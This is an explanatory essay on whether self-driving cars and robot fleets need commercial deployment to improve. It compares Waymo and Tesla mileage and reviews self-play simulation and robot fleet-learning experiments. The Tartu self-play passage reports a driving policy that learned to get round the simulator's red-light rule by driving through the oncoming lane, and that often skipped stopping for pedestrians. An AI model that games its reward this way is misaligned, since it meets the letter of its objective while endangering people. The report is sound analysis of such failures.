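### Practice without customers

On-policy data records situations that the system's own actions led to, rather than ones a human operator reached. A deployed fleet produces it in bulk, but so does any setup in which the policy acts. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, with a human expert supplying corrections in the racing game Super Tux Kart and a planning program supplying them in Super Mario Bros.

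A carmaker worried about how its cars handle the strip beside the kerb could put a car there hundreds of times, on a closed track or in a simulator, and record how it gets back. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of the same driving model, one trained in simulation and the other on recordings of expert driving. When both start near the edge of the road, the simulator-trained version slows down and steers back into its lane, while the version trained on recordings drifts off the road. The simulator-trained version had often been near the edge during training, but the experts had rarely gone there.

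Waymo's history shows how far a company can get with testing and simulation. Its first driverless car could not have learned from driverless miles, because there weren't any. According to Waymo's *Where the next 10 million miles will take us*, by October 2018 the company had driven 10 million miles on public roads in 25 cities, and about 400 people in Phoenix were using its early service. Most of those miles must have come from testing, because 400 riders could not have accounted for them. Waymo was also simulating 10 million miles every day and was about to pass 7 billion simulated miles in total. Its engineers could recreate any encounter from the road and make it harder, for example by changing how the other vehicles moved.

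### Learning to drive without human examples

A group at Apple has taken practice in simulation much further. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, built a simulator called GigaFlow and trained a driving policy in it without any recordings of human drivers. The policy learned through self-play, practising with copies of itself, so the other drivers were always at its own skill level.

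Each simulated world holds up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. The same network controls all of them, but with different settings. Some settings produce cautious drivers, others produce drivers who tend to run red lights, and a rare few produce drivers who will go against traffic. Every agent gains reward for reaching its destination and keeping to its lane, and loses reward for collisions, traffic violations and jerky driving. The policy never receives other agents' settings or destinations, so it has to handle drivers it can't predict.

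A full training run covers 1.6 billion simulated km, about five times the distance Waymo had driven without a human driver by August 2026. The run takes less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost at under $5 per million km, so the whole run costs less than $8,000. All the driving takes place on eight artificial maps totaling 136 km of road, which the simulator stretches, skews and flips for variety.

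Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three standard benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, with no further training. It beat the best earlier systems on each, including those built specifically for that benchmark. In Waymax, whose scenes come from recordings of real traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. They examined all 187 collisions and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. In long simulated drives, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

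All of these tests took place in simulators. The simulator supplied the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, with some noise added, so the policy had an easier job than a real car, which has to work these out from cameras and other sensors. *SHRED* (2026) points out that GigaFlow's pedestrians and cyclists move by the same equations as its cars. A simulated pedestrian therefore can't step sideways off a kerb.

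A team at the University of Tartu in Estonia has tried to use this approach to develop a self-driving car for their city. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two policies on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. On one set of CARLA routes, the policies scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for GigaFlow's. They concluded that both policies still collided and left the road too often for real use.

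Some of the failures occur because the simulator's rules differ from the rules of the road. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and penalises a car for crossing it. One policy learned to drive around the line through the oncoming lane. At pedestrian crossings, it stopped for waiting pedestrians 39% of the time, since its rewards gave it no incentive to stop. When the team hid the give-way lines at 63 test junctions, the policy behaved differently at only one, so it had probably never learned what the lines were for.

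This is weak evidence against self-play in general, because the Tartu policies were about a tenth the size of GigaFlow's and trained on far less driving. GigaFlow also trained on versions of CARLA's maps, which the Tartu team did not use. It is more worrying that the Tartu policies failed in CARLA until the team randomly varied how strongly each simulated car responded to steering and acceleration. Before that, the policies had learned the exact handling of the cars in one simulator and steered too much or too little in another. A real car with worn tyres on a wet road may handle differently from the cars in either simulator.

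GigaFlow also learns to drive among copies of itself, and people may drive differently. Drivers need shared conventions, such as who goes first at a narrow gap, and identical learners can settle on conventions that work among themselves but confuse human drivers. *SPACeR* (2025) names this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human driving data it takes to fix this. They trained a small policy to imitate recorded drivers, then ran self-play with a penalty for straying too far from what the imitator would do. They tested the resulting policy among replayed human traffic from a public Waymo dataset and counted the scenarios in which it caused a collision.

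| Training | Human driving used | Scenarios with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% |
| Self-play with imitation penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| Self-play with imitation penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with imitation penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% |
| Self-play with imitation penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% |
| Imitation with further simulator training | 52 days | 1.6% |

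Half an hour of recordings cut the rate by two-thirds, and adding more recordings made little difference. The share of scenarios in which the car left the road also rose, from 0.6% to 1.4%. But if these results carry over to real traffic, a developer can get most of the human conventions it needs from an afternoon of recording, without deployment.

The results may not carry over, because the other drivers are replayed from recordings and cannot react to the car. The test can show whether the car fits in with what people did on the day of the recording, but not how they would have responded to it. The streets and starting positions also came from Waymo's recordings, so somebody had to drive there first.

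### What is left over

Human reactions are the hardest data to collect before deployment. A pedestrian may look for eye contact with a driver before crossing, which she can't do if the seat is empty. A company could learn something about this by hiding a test driver from view. But reactions also change as people get used to driverless cars. If pedestrians discover that the cars always stop for them, some may start to step out without looking, and other drivers may learn to cut in. Companies can't record these habits until there are enough driverless cars on the road for people to form them.

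Customers' requests are easier to sample. Customers ask to be dropped off in places a test plan might omit, such as beside a busy market or at a house whose drive is full of bicycles. In 2018 Waymo's cars chose the safest place to stop even if the rider had to walk further, and the company relied on riders' feedback to learn when this was a nuisance. A few hundred volunteers can reveal a lot about problems like this. Developing a household robot would probably require many more, because homes and chores vary more than taxi journeys do.

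A test car meets unforeseen situations as often per mile as a taxi on the same streets, so finding them depends mostly on how many miles a fleet drives. Suppose a certain hazard turns up once every 10 million miles. A test fleet that drives a million miles a year has roughly a one-in-ten chance of meeting it in a year, while a taxi fleet that drives two million miles a week will meet it about ten times a year. One test driver who averages 15 mph for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, covers 30,000 miles, so the tester would need nearly 3,500 drivers to match the taxis. A rich company could pay for that, but it would have to keep paying, whereas the taxi company's passengers pay for its miles.

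A company needs many miles of driving to show that a fault is rare, as well as to train its system. To be 95% confident that a fault occurs less than once in 10 million miles, it needs about 30 million miles in which the fault doesn't appear. GigaFlow can simulate that distance in under seven hours, but this would only measure how often the fault occurs in the simulator. The Tartu policies show how badly a policy can perform even when it moves to another simulator.

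Deployment is strictly necessary for learning only a few things, mainly how people adapt to machines they live among. It is also the cheapest source of experience with rare hazards, though how much that matters depends on how good the substitutes become.

### Knowledge from elsewhere

One substitute for mileage is knowledge that a model has before it drives. Vision-language models learn from large collections of images and text, which presumably include many flooded streets and pickups being towed. A car that could draw on this knowledge might handle its first flooded street sensibly. Waymo uses such a model, trained with Google's Gemini, to give its driving software hints about unfamiliar scenes, such as what a police officer's hand signals mean at a collision. The company finds these models too slow to control a car and too weak at judging space, so a faster system does the driving.

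The hints would not have prevented some of Waymo's recent failures. In May 2026, the software stopped taking account of a police officer when passing traffic hid him, and general knowledge about police officers is little use against that kind of error. The 2025 school-bus fault came from an interaction inside Waymo's own software, so a model could not have learned about it from any collection of images and text. Waymo might have caught either problem in simulation.

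World models are another way to get more from limited experience. These are learned simulators that generate what a car's cameras would record as a scene unfolds. Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, has one called GAIA, and Waymo's simulator can do something similar. Wayve depends on world models, but its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says they recombine and magnify real data and don't replace it, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*.

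### Waymo's claim and Wayve's answer

In August 2026 Waymo published ten lessons from its first 200 million driverless miles. The last is that nothing can replace those miles. Waymo argues that a company can run billions of miles in simulation or under human supervision, but a system matures only when it alone is responsible for the driving, because driverless operation reveals novel situations that people and simulations might mask.

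This is plausible for supervised driving, where a specialist who takes over early prevents Waymo from seeing what the car would have done next. The argument is less straightforward for simulation, because in another of its ten lessons Waymo credits simulators with finding rare events before the cars meet them on the road. Both claims can be true if some hazards appear first in simulation and others first on the road, but then the value of driverless miles depends on how many hazards are in each group, and Waymo gives no figures for that.

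Waymo also says that full autonomy exposes the system to "the true gravity of its decisions". It is hard to see how this improves the software directly, because a network learns the same thing from a recording whether or not anyone was in the driver's seat. But it may well improve the company, because engineers and managers probably examine a strange manoeuvre more closely when there was nobody in the car to stop it.

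Waymo also has a commercial reason to make this claim. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports that Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, wanted to counter the idea that better AI offers a quick route to safe self-driving. Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour Waymo, because it has a head start. It says Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting instead on one large network that turns sensor data directly into steering commands, and it considers the dispute unsettled.

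Kendall argues the opposite. He told Sequoia's podcast that every drive includes something new, so no company can collect every situation in advance and a car has to reason about things it has never encountered. That day, his own car had dealt with a worker unrolling some sort of carpet beside a pedestrian crossing. Wayve trains on recordings from many countries, vehicles and kinds of sensor, many of them from other companies' fleets and dashboard cameras. Kendall's main evidence is that, only four months after first driving in Tokyo, Wayve gave journalists rides there in a Nissan that was also new to it. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) gives some independent support for the general idea, with a method that adapts a driving policy to an unfamiliar city by self-play on the city's map.

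Kendall also has an interest, since Wayve's business depends on carmakers believing that its software can enter a new city quickly. Four months in Tokyo is also evidence about a different capability from the one Waymo describes. A press demonstration shows that a car can cope with ordinary traffic in a new place, perhaps very well. But it lasts only a few hours, so it provides almost no evidence of how the car would handle a hazard that occurs once in 10 million miles. A service with no human drivers will eventually meet such a hazard.

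Waymo has never published a comparison of its software trained with and without driverless miles, and its rivals can't make that comparison for it. But they could still show that the miles are replaceable, at least for a company that starts later and with better models, if Wayve or Waabi ran a driverless service as safely as Waymo's after a twentieth of the driverless miles.

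## What robot experiments show when experience grows

Robotics researchers can estimate how much experience helps a policy by making a comparison that Waymo has never published. They test the policy, let robots run it, retrain it on the records of those runs, and test it again on the same tasks to see how much its success has changed. The largest such experiment, in October 2026, used 96 robots.

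The experiments start with a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "Pack the phone", and produces arm movements. People teach it a task by steering the robot's arms remotely, and the model learns to copy the movements. According to *π*0.6* (2025), a web article by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, it isn't hard to get a robot to succeed half the time this way, but it's very hard to make it succeed every time because errors compound.

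### Telling a robot which actions helped

Physical Intelligence's method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, expert corrections and the robot's own attempts. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle that developers can run once or several times. The robot attempts the task, and a person records whether it succeeded. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over when the robot goes wrong. A second model, the value function, then learns from all the records to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done, and gives a very bad score to situations that lead to failure.

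RECAP judges an action by how it changes that estimate. Suppose a robot making espresso has an estimated 100 steps to go and takes ten steps to pick up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee. If the estimate then falls to 80, the robot is ten steps ahead of schedule, and the action has an advantage of 100 − 10 − 80 = +10. If the robot grips the portafilter at a bad angle, the estimate might instead rise to 115, for an advantage of 100 − 10 − 115 = −25. RECAP assigns this negative advantage to the grip, even though the trouble appears only later, when the portafilter won't fit the machine.

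The software labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and negative otherwise. It labels every human correction positive. The policy trains on both positive and negative actions, with their labels attached, and during deployment the software prompts it for positive actions.

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on stationary two-armed robots that folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso. They measured throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, which rises when a robot works faster or fails less. RECAP more than doubled throughput for espresso and for the most varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks.

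These gains can't be credited to the robot's own practice alone, because the new data also included the experts' corrections. But Amin and colleagues argue that corrections mostly fix large mistakes, and that an expert who interrupts a robot can do little for its overall speed. If so, a good part of the higher throughput probably came from the robot's own attempts. The learning method also mattered, since a more traditional form of reinforcement learning did considerably worse with the same records.

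### Sixteen robots and one policy

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled the experience of 16 two-armed robots made by the Chinese company AgiBot, all running a single policy. Four robots did four kinds of grocery restocking. The other twelve worked three to a task, brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing cocktails or packing shoes.

The policy first learned from demonstrations. Wang and colleagues then trained it, along with a value model, on 652.5 hours of older recordings, about a third of which showed failures. Finally, the robots worked for four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of new experience. People judged the outcomes and took over when a robot needed correcting. The training software drew about equally on old and new recordings and sent the robots an updated policy every 50 training steps.

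In an eight-hour run of this loop with 16 robots, a new recording typically became available for training in 41 seconds, and a new policy typically reached a robot in 38 seconds. Waymo took at least 32 days to deal with each of the four faults in the earlier table, but it also had to check that each correction was fit for public roads. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety.

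The average score across the eight tasks was 0.76 after demonstrations, 0.88 after training on the older recordings and 0.95 after the four hours of practice. Most of the gain from practice came from the four longer tasks, where the score rose from 0.79 to 0.91. The grocery tasks had little room to improve, because their score was already 0.97.

The final score, often given as a 95% success rate, includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of jobs the robots finished. The grocery tasks counted only complete successes, but on the longer jobs human evaluators gave credit for each step, with half marks for a step that needed a retry. A robot that completes the first five of six tea-making steps perfectly but fails the last one scores 0.83.

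Wang and colleagues also replaced their value model with a more standard one and left everything else the same. Their model predicts a range of possible outcomes for each situation, so a rare success isn't averaged away. Practice raised the overall score from 0.88 to 0.95 with their model, and from 0.84 to 0.88 with the standard one. Better research can therefore make a fleet's experience more valuable without making the fleet larger.

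### How failures choose which successes to copy

Both methods need people who can take over a robot and show it what to do, and a company may struggle to find enough of them for a large fleet. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), from Tsinghua University, AgiBot and the computing company Infinigence AI, tried to do without these people once the robots had reached a reasonable standard. Their method, FERT, trains the policy only on successful attempts and uses the failures to decide which parts of those successes to practise most.

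Suppose a lid topples over as a robot tries to close a phone box, and an operator marks the attempt as a failure. The software takes up to three seconds of the recording, ending a third of a second before the attempt stopped. It then searches the fleet's successful attempts, including those by other robots, for the ten stretches with the most similar camera images and arm positions. It extends each stretch by a second at both ends, so that the policy also learns how to get into and out of that situation, and uses these stretches more often in training.

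Each one-second sequence of actions has a weight that starts at 0.5, and training picks sequences in proportion to their weights. After each search, the software multiplies every weight by 0.88, then adds as much as 1 if the sequence lies in one of the chosen stretches. The weight of a new sequence that shows a lid going on properly rises to 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44. The weight of one that shows a robot picking up a cable falls to 0.44, so training is about three times as likely to pick the lid sequence.

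Yu and colleagues give a mathematical reason for concentrating on weak points. In their simplified model, a job consists of separate stages, and the benefit of training on a success at one stage is proportional to the square of that stage's failure rate. Training on a success therefore helps four times as much at a stage that fails 20% of the time as at one that fails 10% of the time. The result covers only a single small update and assumes that the search gives more weight to stages that fail more often. FERT also can't help with a stage that no robot can complete, because the fleet would have no success to copy.

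### Results at each fleet size

The five tasks were arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a charger and then unplugging and moving a phone, assembling a stool, and packing a phone with its accessories. Average success was 36.3% after training on demonstrations, and human corrections then raised it to 81.0%. The robots then practised with FERT for seven or eight hours without further corrections. Yu and colleagues tested each resulting policy 120 times, on two robots that had supplied none of the training data.

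With the largest fleet for each task, success rates ranged from 93.3% to 99.2% and averaged 97.3%. The success rate for packing the phone rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, or from 25 failures in 120 attempts to two. The table gives the success rate at each fleet size.

| Task | Before practice | 2 robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arranging | 98.3% | | 96.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% | | | |
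| Clothes folding | 85.8% | | 83.3% | 94.2% | 98.3% | | | |
| Phone charging | 60.0% | 40.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% | | | |
| Stool assembly | 81.7% | | | 75.0% | 92.5% | 93.3% | | |
| Phone packaging | 79.2% | | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

For a given task, each robot practised for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so a fleet twice as large collected about twice as much experience. In phone packaging, failures in 120 attempts fell from 16 with 16 robots to nine with 32, six with 64 and two with 96. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall, but it could explain the last step, because the 95% confidence intervals for the success rates overlap. The interval is 89.5% to 97.7% for the 64-robot policy and 94.1% to 99.5% for the 96-robot policy. These intervals also exclude chance variation in training.

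With the smallest fleets, practice made the policy worse in all five tasks, although for flowers and clothes it lost only two or three successes in 120 attempts. After eight robots spent a working day packing phones, the policy's success rate fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet may not collect successes varied enough to match its failures. A company with eight robots could have run this loop and concluded that experience did not improve the policy.

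It is also unclear whether the number of robots matters in itself or only the total hours. The experiment did not compare 96 robots practising for one day with twelve practising for eight, which would collect about as much experience. An earlier stage of the work suggests that variety matters. When all the human corrections for stool assembly came from a single robot, success on the test robots fell from 63.3% to 1.7%, perhaps because the policy had adapted to one machine's surroundings and one operator's habits. Even robots of the same model performed differently during the 96-robot run, with some succeeding in most of their attempts and others failing in most of theirs.

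Yu and colleagues also varied the method while 16 robots packed phones. The standard version raised the success rate from 79.2% to 86.7%. When training drew evenly on all the successful attempts, the rate instead fell from 79.2% to 64.2%. When the software left out the extra second at either end of each stretch, it fell to 57.5%. Four of the six variants tested ended below the starting policy. Experience from 16 robots could thus make the policy better or worse, depending on choices made entirely in software.

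Comparisons with other methods are harder to interpret. In these tests a version of RECAP reached only 75.0% on phone packaging, but it had 458 new attempts to learn from, whereas the 96 robots using FERT made 9,834. FERT also did better than six human operators steering the same kind of robot remotely, who succeeded 75.0% of the time, with individual rates from 25% to 95%. A person packing a phone by hand would presumably do much better.

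### The labour that remains

FERT removes the need for new corrections but still requires human labour. In the 96-robot run, operators labelled outcomes, reset scenes and watched for danger while the fleet completed about 24 attempts a minute. Resetting the phone-packaging task takes considerable work because it has ten steps and involves a phone, a case, a manual, a cable and a charger.

Outside the lunch break, an average of about 65 of the 96 robots were moving. Faults interrupted some part of the fleet every 22 minutes but accounted for only 1.3% of robot time, because the software restarted a failed robot without stopping the others. Most of the idle robots were therefore probably waiting for people. A fleet ten times as large would need no more experts to demonstrate corrections, but it would need about ten times as many resets and labels unless somebody automated them.

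Labels take less skill than corrections, and some tasks could supply them automatically. A scale could show that a charger is missing from a box, though it wouldn't detect a scratched phone. Resets are harder to avoid in a practice hall, but a working factory doesn't need them in the same form because it removes each finished box and brings in parts for the next.

### Practice with and without customers

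All three groups describe their work as learning from deployment, but most of this experience came from practice rather than from serving real users. Yu and colleagues' robots worked at a single site on tasks with a fixed order of steps, and operators reset the scene after each attempt. Wang and colleagues varied the objects, shelves and instructions, but they assigned the robots' tasks for a four-hour session and describe no customers.

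The experiments are therefore good evidence of gains from experience, but very little evidence of gains from commercial deployment. They suggest that a company may not need customers to train robots for a task it can specify in advance. For packing one model of phone, for example, it could fill a hall with robots, pay people to label the data and reset the task, and install the trained policy afterwards. The 96-robot run took about 660 robot-hours, which is modest compared with the mileage driving companies collect.

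Such a policy still might not be ready for a factory. At 98.3% success, about one box in 60 fails. If a box takes about three minutes, each robot fails about once every three hours, and a factory with 96 robots gets a bad box roughly every two minutes. The factory might accept this if a worker can quickly repack the box, but not if each failure damages a phone.

The tests also included little that the robots had not practised. The T-shirts were pink, green and blue in both training and testing, and all started flat on the table. Testing on new robots was a serious check on whether the policy had learned one machine's quirks, but it gives little evidence of how the policy would handle crumpled shirts or a change in the supplier's cardboard. A practising fleet encounters only the variation that its operators think to provide and whatever happens by accident.

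Paying customers could therefore add variation that nobody planned. They also have their own reasons to supply the parts and check the results, which could make each attempt much cheaper for the developer. These experiments do not measure either benefit, because they do not compare robots that learned at customers' sites with robots that practised for as long elsewhere.

### Reports from a factory, a home and a coffee machine

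Physical Intelligence comes closest to showing robots working in commercial conditions. It published a video of a robot assembling and labelling 59 chocolate boxes in a real factory. Another robot folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in an unfamiliar home. A third made espresso drinks from 5:30 in the morning until 11:30 at night. Amin and colleagues describe the espresso run as 13 hours straight, but the times on the company's page are 18 hours apart. The two accounts may refer to different runs or treat breaks differently.

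These runs show what a trained policy can do outside a laboratory, but not how much it improved by working there. The company's article gives no success rates for the factory from before and after the policy learned from its work, and does not name the factory or say whether the factory paid. The sample is also small. Even if all 59 boxes were perfect, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5%.

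In November 2025, Physical Intelligence, one of the leading developers of learning robots, still described learning from wide deployment as a future possibility. The company wrote that such experience "might become a significant source of training data" as robots spread. It also invited companies with robots in real use to work with it, so it was still looking for partners who could supply this experience on a large scale.

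Two outside groups have tested modified versions of RECAP. Wang and colleagues' version raised the average score on their eight tasks from 0.76 to 0.85. Yu and colleagues' version raised average success on their five tasks from 81.0% to 85.8%, although it made phone packaging slightly worse. Each group was comparing RECAP with its own method and had an interest in beating it, so their finding that RECAP usually helps is fairly credible.

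The reports from the factory and the home have had less scrutiny. *π*₀.₆* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes hours of laundry folding in real homes and reliable box assembly in a factory. The version that the academic conference Robotics: Science and Systems published in July 2026 also includes these reports. Conference reviewers can question a paper's methods and statistics, but they don't normally visit the factory to check the results.

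## Tesla and Waymo: two fleets, two kinds of experience

The robot experiments compared each policy with an earlier version of itself. Road driving offers a rougher comparison, between two companies whose cars gather experience in different ways. Tesla sells cars to the public, and owners can pay for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system. FSD has more than 1.7 million active subscriptions, according to TPR's *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* (2026). Waymo runs its cars as taxis with nobody in the driver's seat.

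Tesla's much larger deployment has not made its cars far better than Waymo's at driving alone. By early May 2026, Tesla's customers had covered more than 10 billion miles with FSD, about 45 times Waymo's driverless mileage at the end of March. But by late July, Tesla had driven only 380,000 miles with nobody supervising, less than Waymo drives in a day.

### Musk's mileage thresholds

In 2016, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, expected regulators around the world to want about 6 billion miles of driving before they approved self-driving. In January 2026 he said that "safe unsupervised self-driving" requires about 10 billion miles of training data. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training* reports that he was commenting on the chipmaker Nvidia, which had announced plans to work with carmakers on automated driving. Tesla's supporters replied that Nvidia would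 be far behind on real-world training. Tesla itself had nearly 7.3 billion miles at the time, still short of Musk's new figure.

Tesla's customers reached the 10-billion-mile mark in about four months, because they increased their daily mileage with FSD from 14 million at the start of the year to 29 million by late April, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). Tesla did not release driverless software to them at that point. By then, Musk was promising it for the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest, and in October Ashok Elluswamy said it might come in the second quarter of 2027.

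Elluswamy was also describing a service limited to certain zones. Owners will be able to add their cars to a taxi network that Tesla manages, and the cars will drive unsupervised only where that network already operates, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*. Tesla has told FSD buyers with an older onboard computer, HW3, that their cars cannot support driverless operation.

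A delay of a year doesn't prove Musk wrong, since a company needs time to train on new recordings and test the result. But Tesla didn't need 10 billion miles to start some driverless driving. Its taxis had been driving in Dallas without supervision since April, before the fleet reached that total, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

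It is also unclear what Musk was counting. CleanTechnica asked whether the 10 billion included miles from years ago, when FSD was much worse and needed constant correction. "Training data" might not mean FSD miles, because Tesla also learns from owners who drive by hand. A million cars that each cover 10,000 miles a year would together cover 10 billion, and Tesla has several million cars. Tesla probably passed 10 billion miles long ago if Musk was counting all of that driving, but it may be nowhere near that if he meant only the clips that Tesla selects and trains on.

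Tesla's public counter measures neither of these. Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग* (2026) explains that each car sends Tesla its mileage and driving mode when the driver parks, and that the total combines old and new versions of the software. Waymo says it has driven more than 20 billion miles in simulation, which is at least double the threshold if simulated miles count as training data.

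### Counting driverless miles

Tesla's taxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in every car. On an earnings call in July 2026, the company reported its first 380,000 miles without monitors and claimed there had been "zero notable incidents" during them (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The total reached a million miles by 3 September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). By then, Tesla had removed the monitors from most of its taxis outside the San Francisco Bay Area.

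Waymo (2023) reported on its first million driverless miles three and a half years before Tesla reported on its own. Waymo's total reached 127 million by September 2025 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025) and passed 220 million by March 2026 (Alvarez, *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, 2026). Waymo's latest figure is 271.3 million through June 2026, so the title of its August lessons cautiously rounds down to "200+ million". Phoenix accounts for 92 million of these miles and the San Francisco Bay Area for 82 million. The company adds about 50 million a quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026).

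Tesla's two most recent figures are hard to reconcile. On 24 November its counter of miles driven without a monitor passed an estimated 6 million. On 2 December the company announced more than 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari could not tell whether the new figure included supervised rides (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). 每日经济新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务累计里程已超1000万英里* (2026) reported all of those miles as driverless.

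If both figures counted the same thing, Tesla's taxis would have driven 4 million miles in eight days, or 500,000 a day. Tesla board member Kimbal Musk put the fleet at about 700 cars in Austin and 1,000 in Dallas, according to Teslarati's *Welcome to Vice City* (2026). Each of those roughly 1,700 cars would have had to cover almost 300 miles a day, which takes about 20 hours at an average of 15 mph. The larger figure probably includes rides with a monitor in the car, so the 6 million figure is safer to use.

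| Date | Tesla, supervised | Tesla, driverless | Waymo, driverless | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | | | 1 million | Waymo |
| End of September 2025 | | | 127 million | CleanTechnica |
| End of March 2026 | | | over 220 million | Alvarez |
| Early May 2026 | over 10 billion | | | Electrek |
| End of June 2026 | | | 271.3 million | Waymo |
| 22 July 2026 | | 380,000 | | Compton |
| 3 September 2026 | | 1 million | | Dow |
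| End of September 2026 | | nearly 2 million | | UA.News |
| 24 November 2026 | 18.0 billion | over 6 million (estimate) | | Amar Ujala |
| 2 December 2026 | | over 10 million (may include supervised miles) | | Kothari |

### What a supervised mile is worth

One explanation for the gap is that when a supervising driver intervenes, the recording doesn't show how the error would have ended. Suppose two versions of FSD both brake late behind a stopped lorry. One would have stopped with a metre to spare, and the other would have hit the lorry. A careful owner takes over both times, so Tesla gets two nearly identical recordings.

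The recordings are still useful because they are on-policy data up to the moment the owner takes over, and what the owner does next is much like the corrections an expert provides in DAgger. Owners are less dependable than those experts, though, because they also take over when they are in a hurry or have changed their minds about where to go.

Owners also sometimes fail to take over in time. In May, Tesla's safety page listed one major collision for every 5.3 million miles driven with FSD, according to Electrek. At 29 million miles a day, that is five or six a day. Other drivers will have caused some of them, and critics say how Tesla counts crashes makes FSD look safer than it is. But Tesla evidently has many recordings of what happens when nobody corrects the software.

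Another explanation is that most of Tesla's miles are routine. According to Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack ‘Safe Unsupervised’ FSD*, only 3.7 billion of the first 10 billion were in cities, and the rest were mostly on highways, where crashes are much rarer. The city share has since risen. But even 3.7 billion city miles is about 17 times Waymo's driverless total at the end of March.

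Tesla's fleet also meets rare hazards more often. A hazard that turns up once every 10 million miles would appear about three times a day in Tesla's fleet, which drives 29 million miles a day. Waymo's cars drive a little over 4 million miles a week, so they would meet it about once every two and a half weeks. Tesla still depends on its triggers to catch such moments. Routine miles make Tesla's average mile less valuable, but they don't explain why Tesla has done so much less driverless driving than Waymo despite meeting more rare hazards.

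Supervised miles also have the clear advantage of variety. TPR describes an 89-year-old woman whose Tesla drives her to her home outside Denver along a dirt track barely wide enough for two cars, with a steep drop on one side. The car stopped to let an SUV squeeze past. A taxi company would have little reason to send its cars up that track, while Tesla gets the experience from a paying customer. But the recording doesn't show how the SUV's driver would have behaved if he had seen an empty driver's seat.

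Driverless miles can have the same gap as supervised ones if someone is controlling the car remotely. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article by a critic of Tesla, counts five interventions by the company's remote operators in NHTSA's latest crash reports.

### Differences that more miles won't remove

Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Tesla's taxis rely on cameras. This is partly a difference in data, because a recording contains only what the sensors picked up, but it is mainly a difference in hardware. More recordings of low sun can teach a network to make better use of images with glare, but they can't restore detail that the camera never captured. Waymo calls multiple kinds of sensor indispensable. Tesla has argued that camera-based networks are the core of the solution,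 and its driverless taxis show that cameras are enough for at least some driverless trips.

The onboard computer also limits what a car can do, however much data its maker has. Tesla's new version of FSD, v15, has roughly ten times as many parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) as earlier versions, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). A bigger network needs a faster computer to run in real time. The HW3 cars have contributed to Tesla's total for years, but their owners will need new hardware to benefit fully from what Tesla has learned.

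Waymo also had an easier task because it kept to areas that it had mapped and tested with specialists at the wheel, while FSD has to work wherever Tesla's customers drive. This helps explain how Waymo could start driverless service with so much less experience, since driving reliably in part of Phoenix takes less capability than driving reliably across North America. It explains less of the gap in 2026, because Tesla's taxis also keep to zones. UA.News reported that in October they mainly used low-speed routes and mostly avoided highways and the more complex parts of cities.

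Finally, driverless mileage depends on how much risk a company accepts and what the law allows. Waymo takes legal responsibility for its cars' driving, whereas Tesla leaves it with owners who use FSD. California still requires a safety driver in Tesla's taxis, so almost all of Tesla's driverless miles come from Texas and Florida. Tesla has also delayed a larger expansion until more of v15 is ready, according to Teslarati. With the same software, a more reckless company could have driven 10 million driverless miles by July without having more capable cars.

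### Crash rates as a better measure

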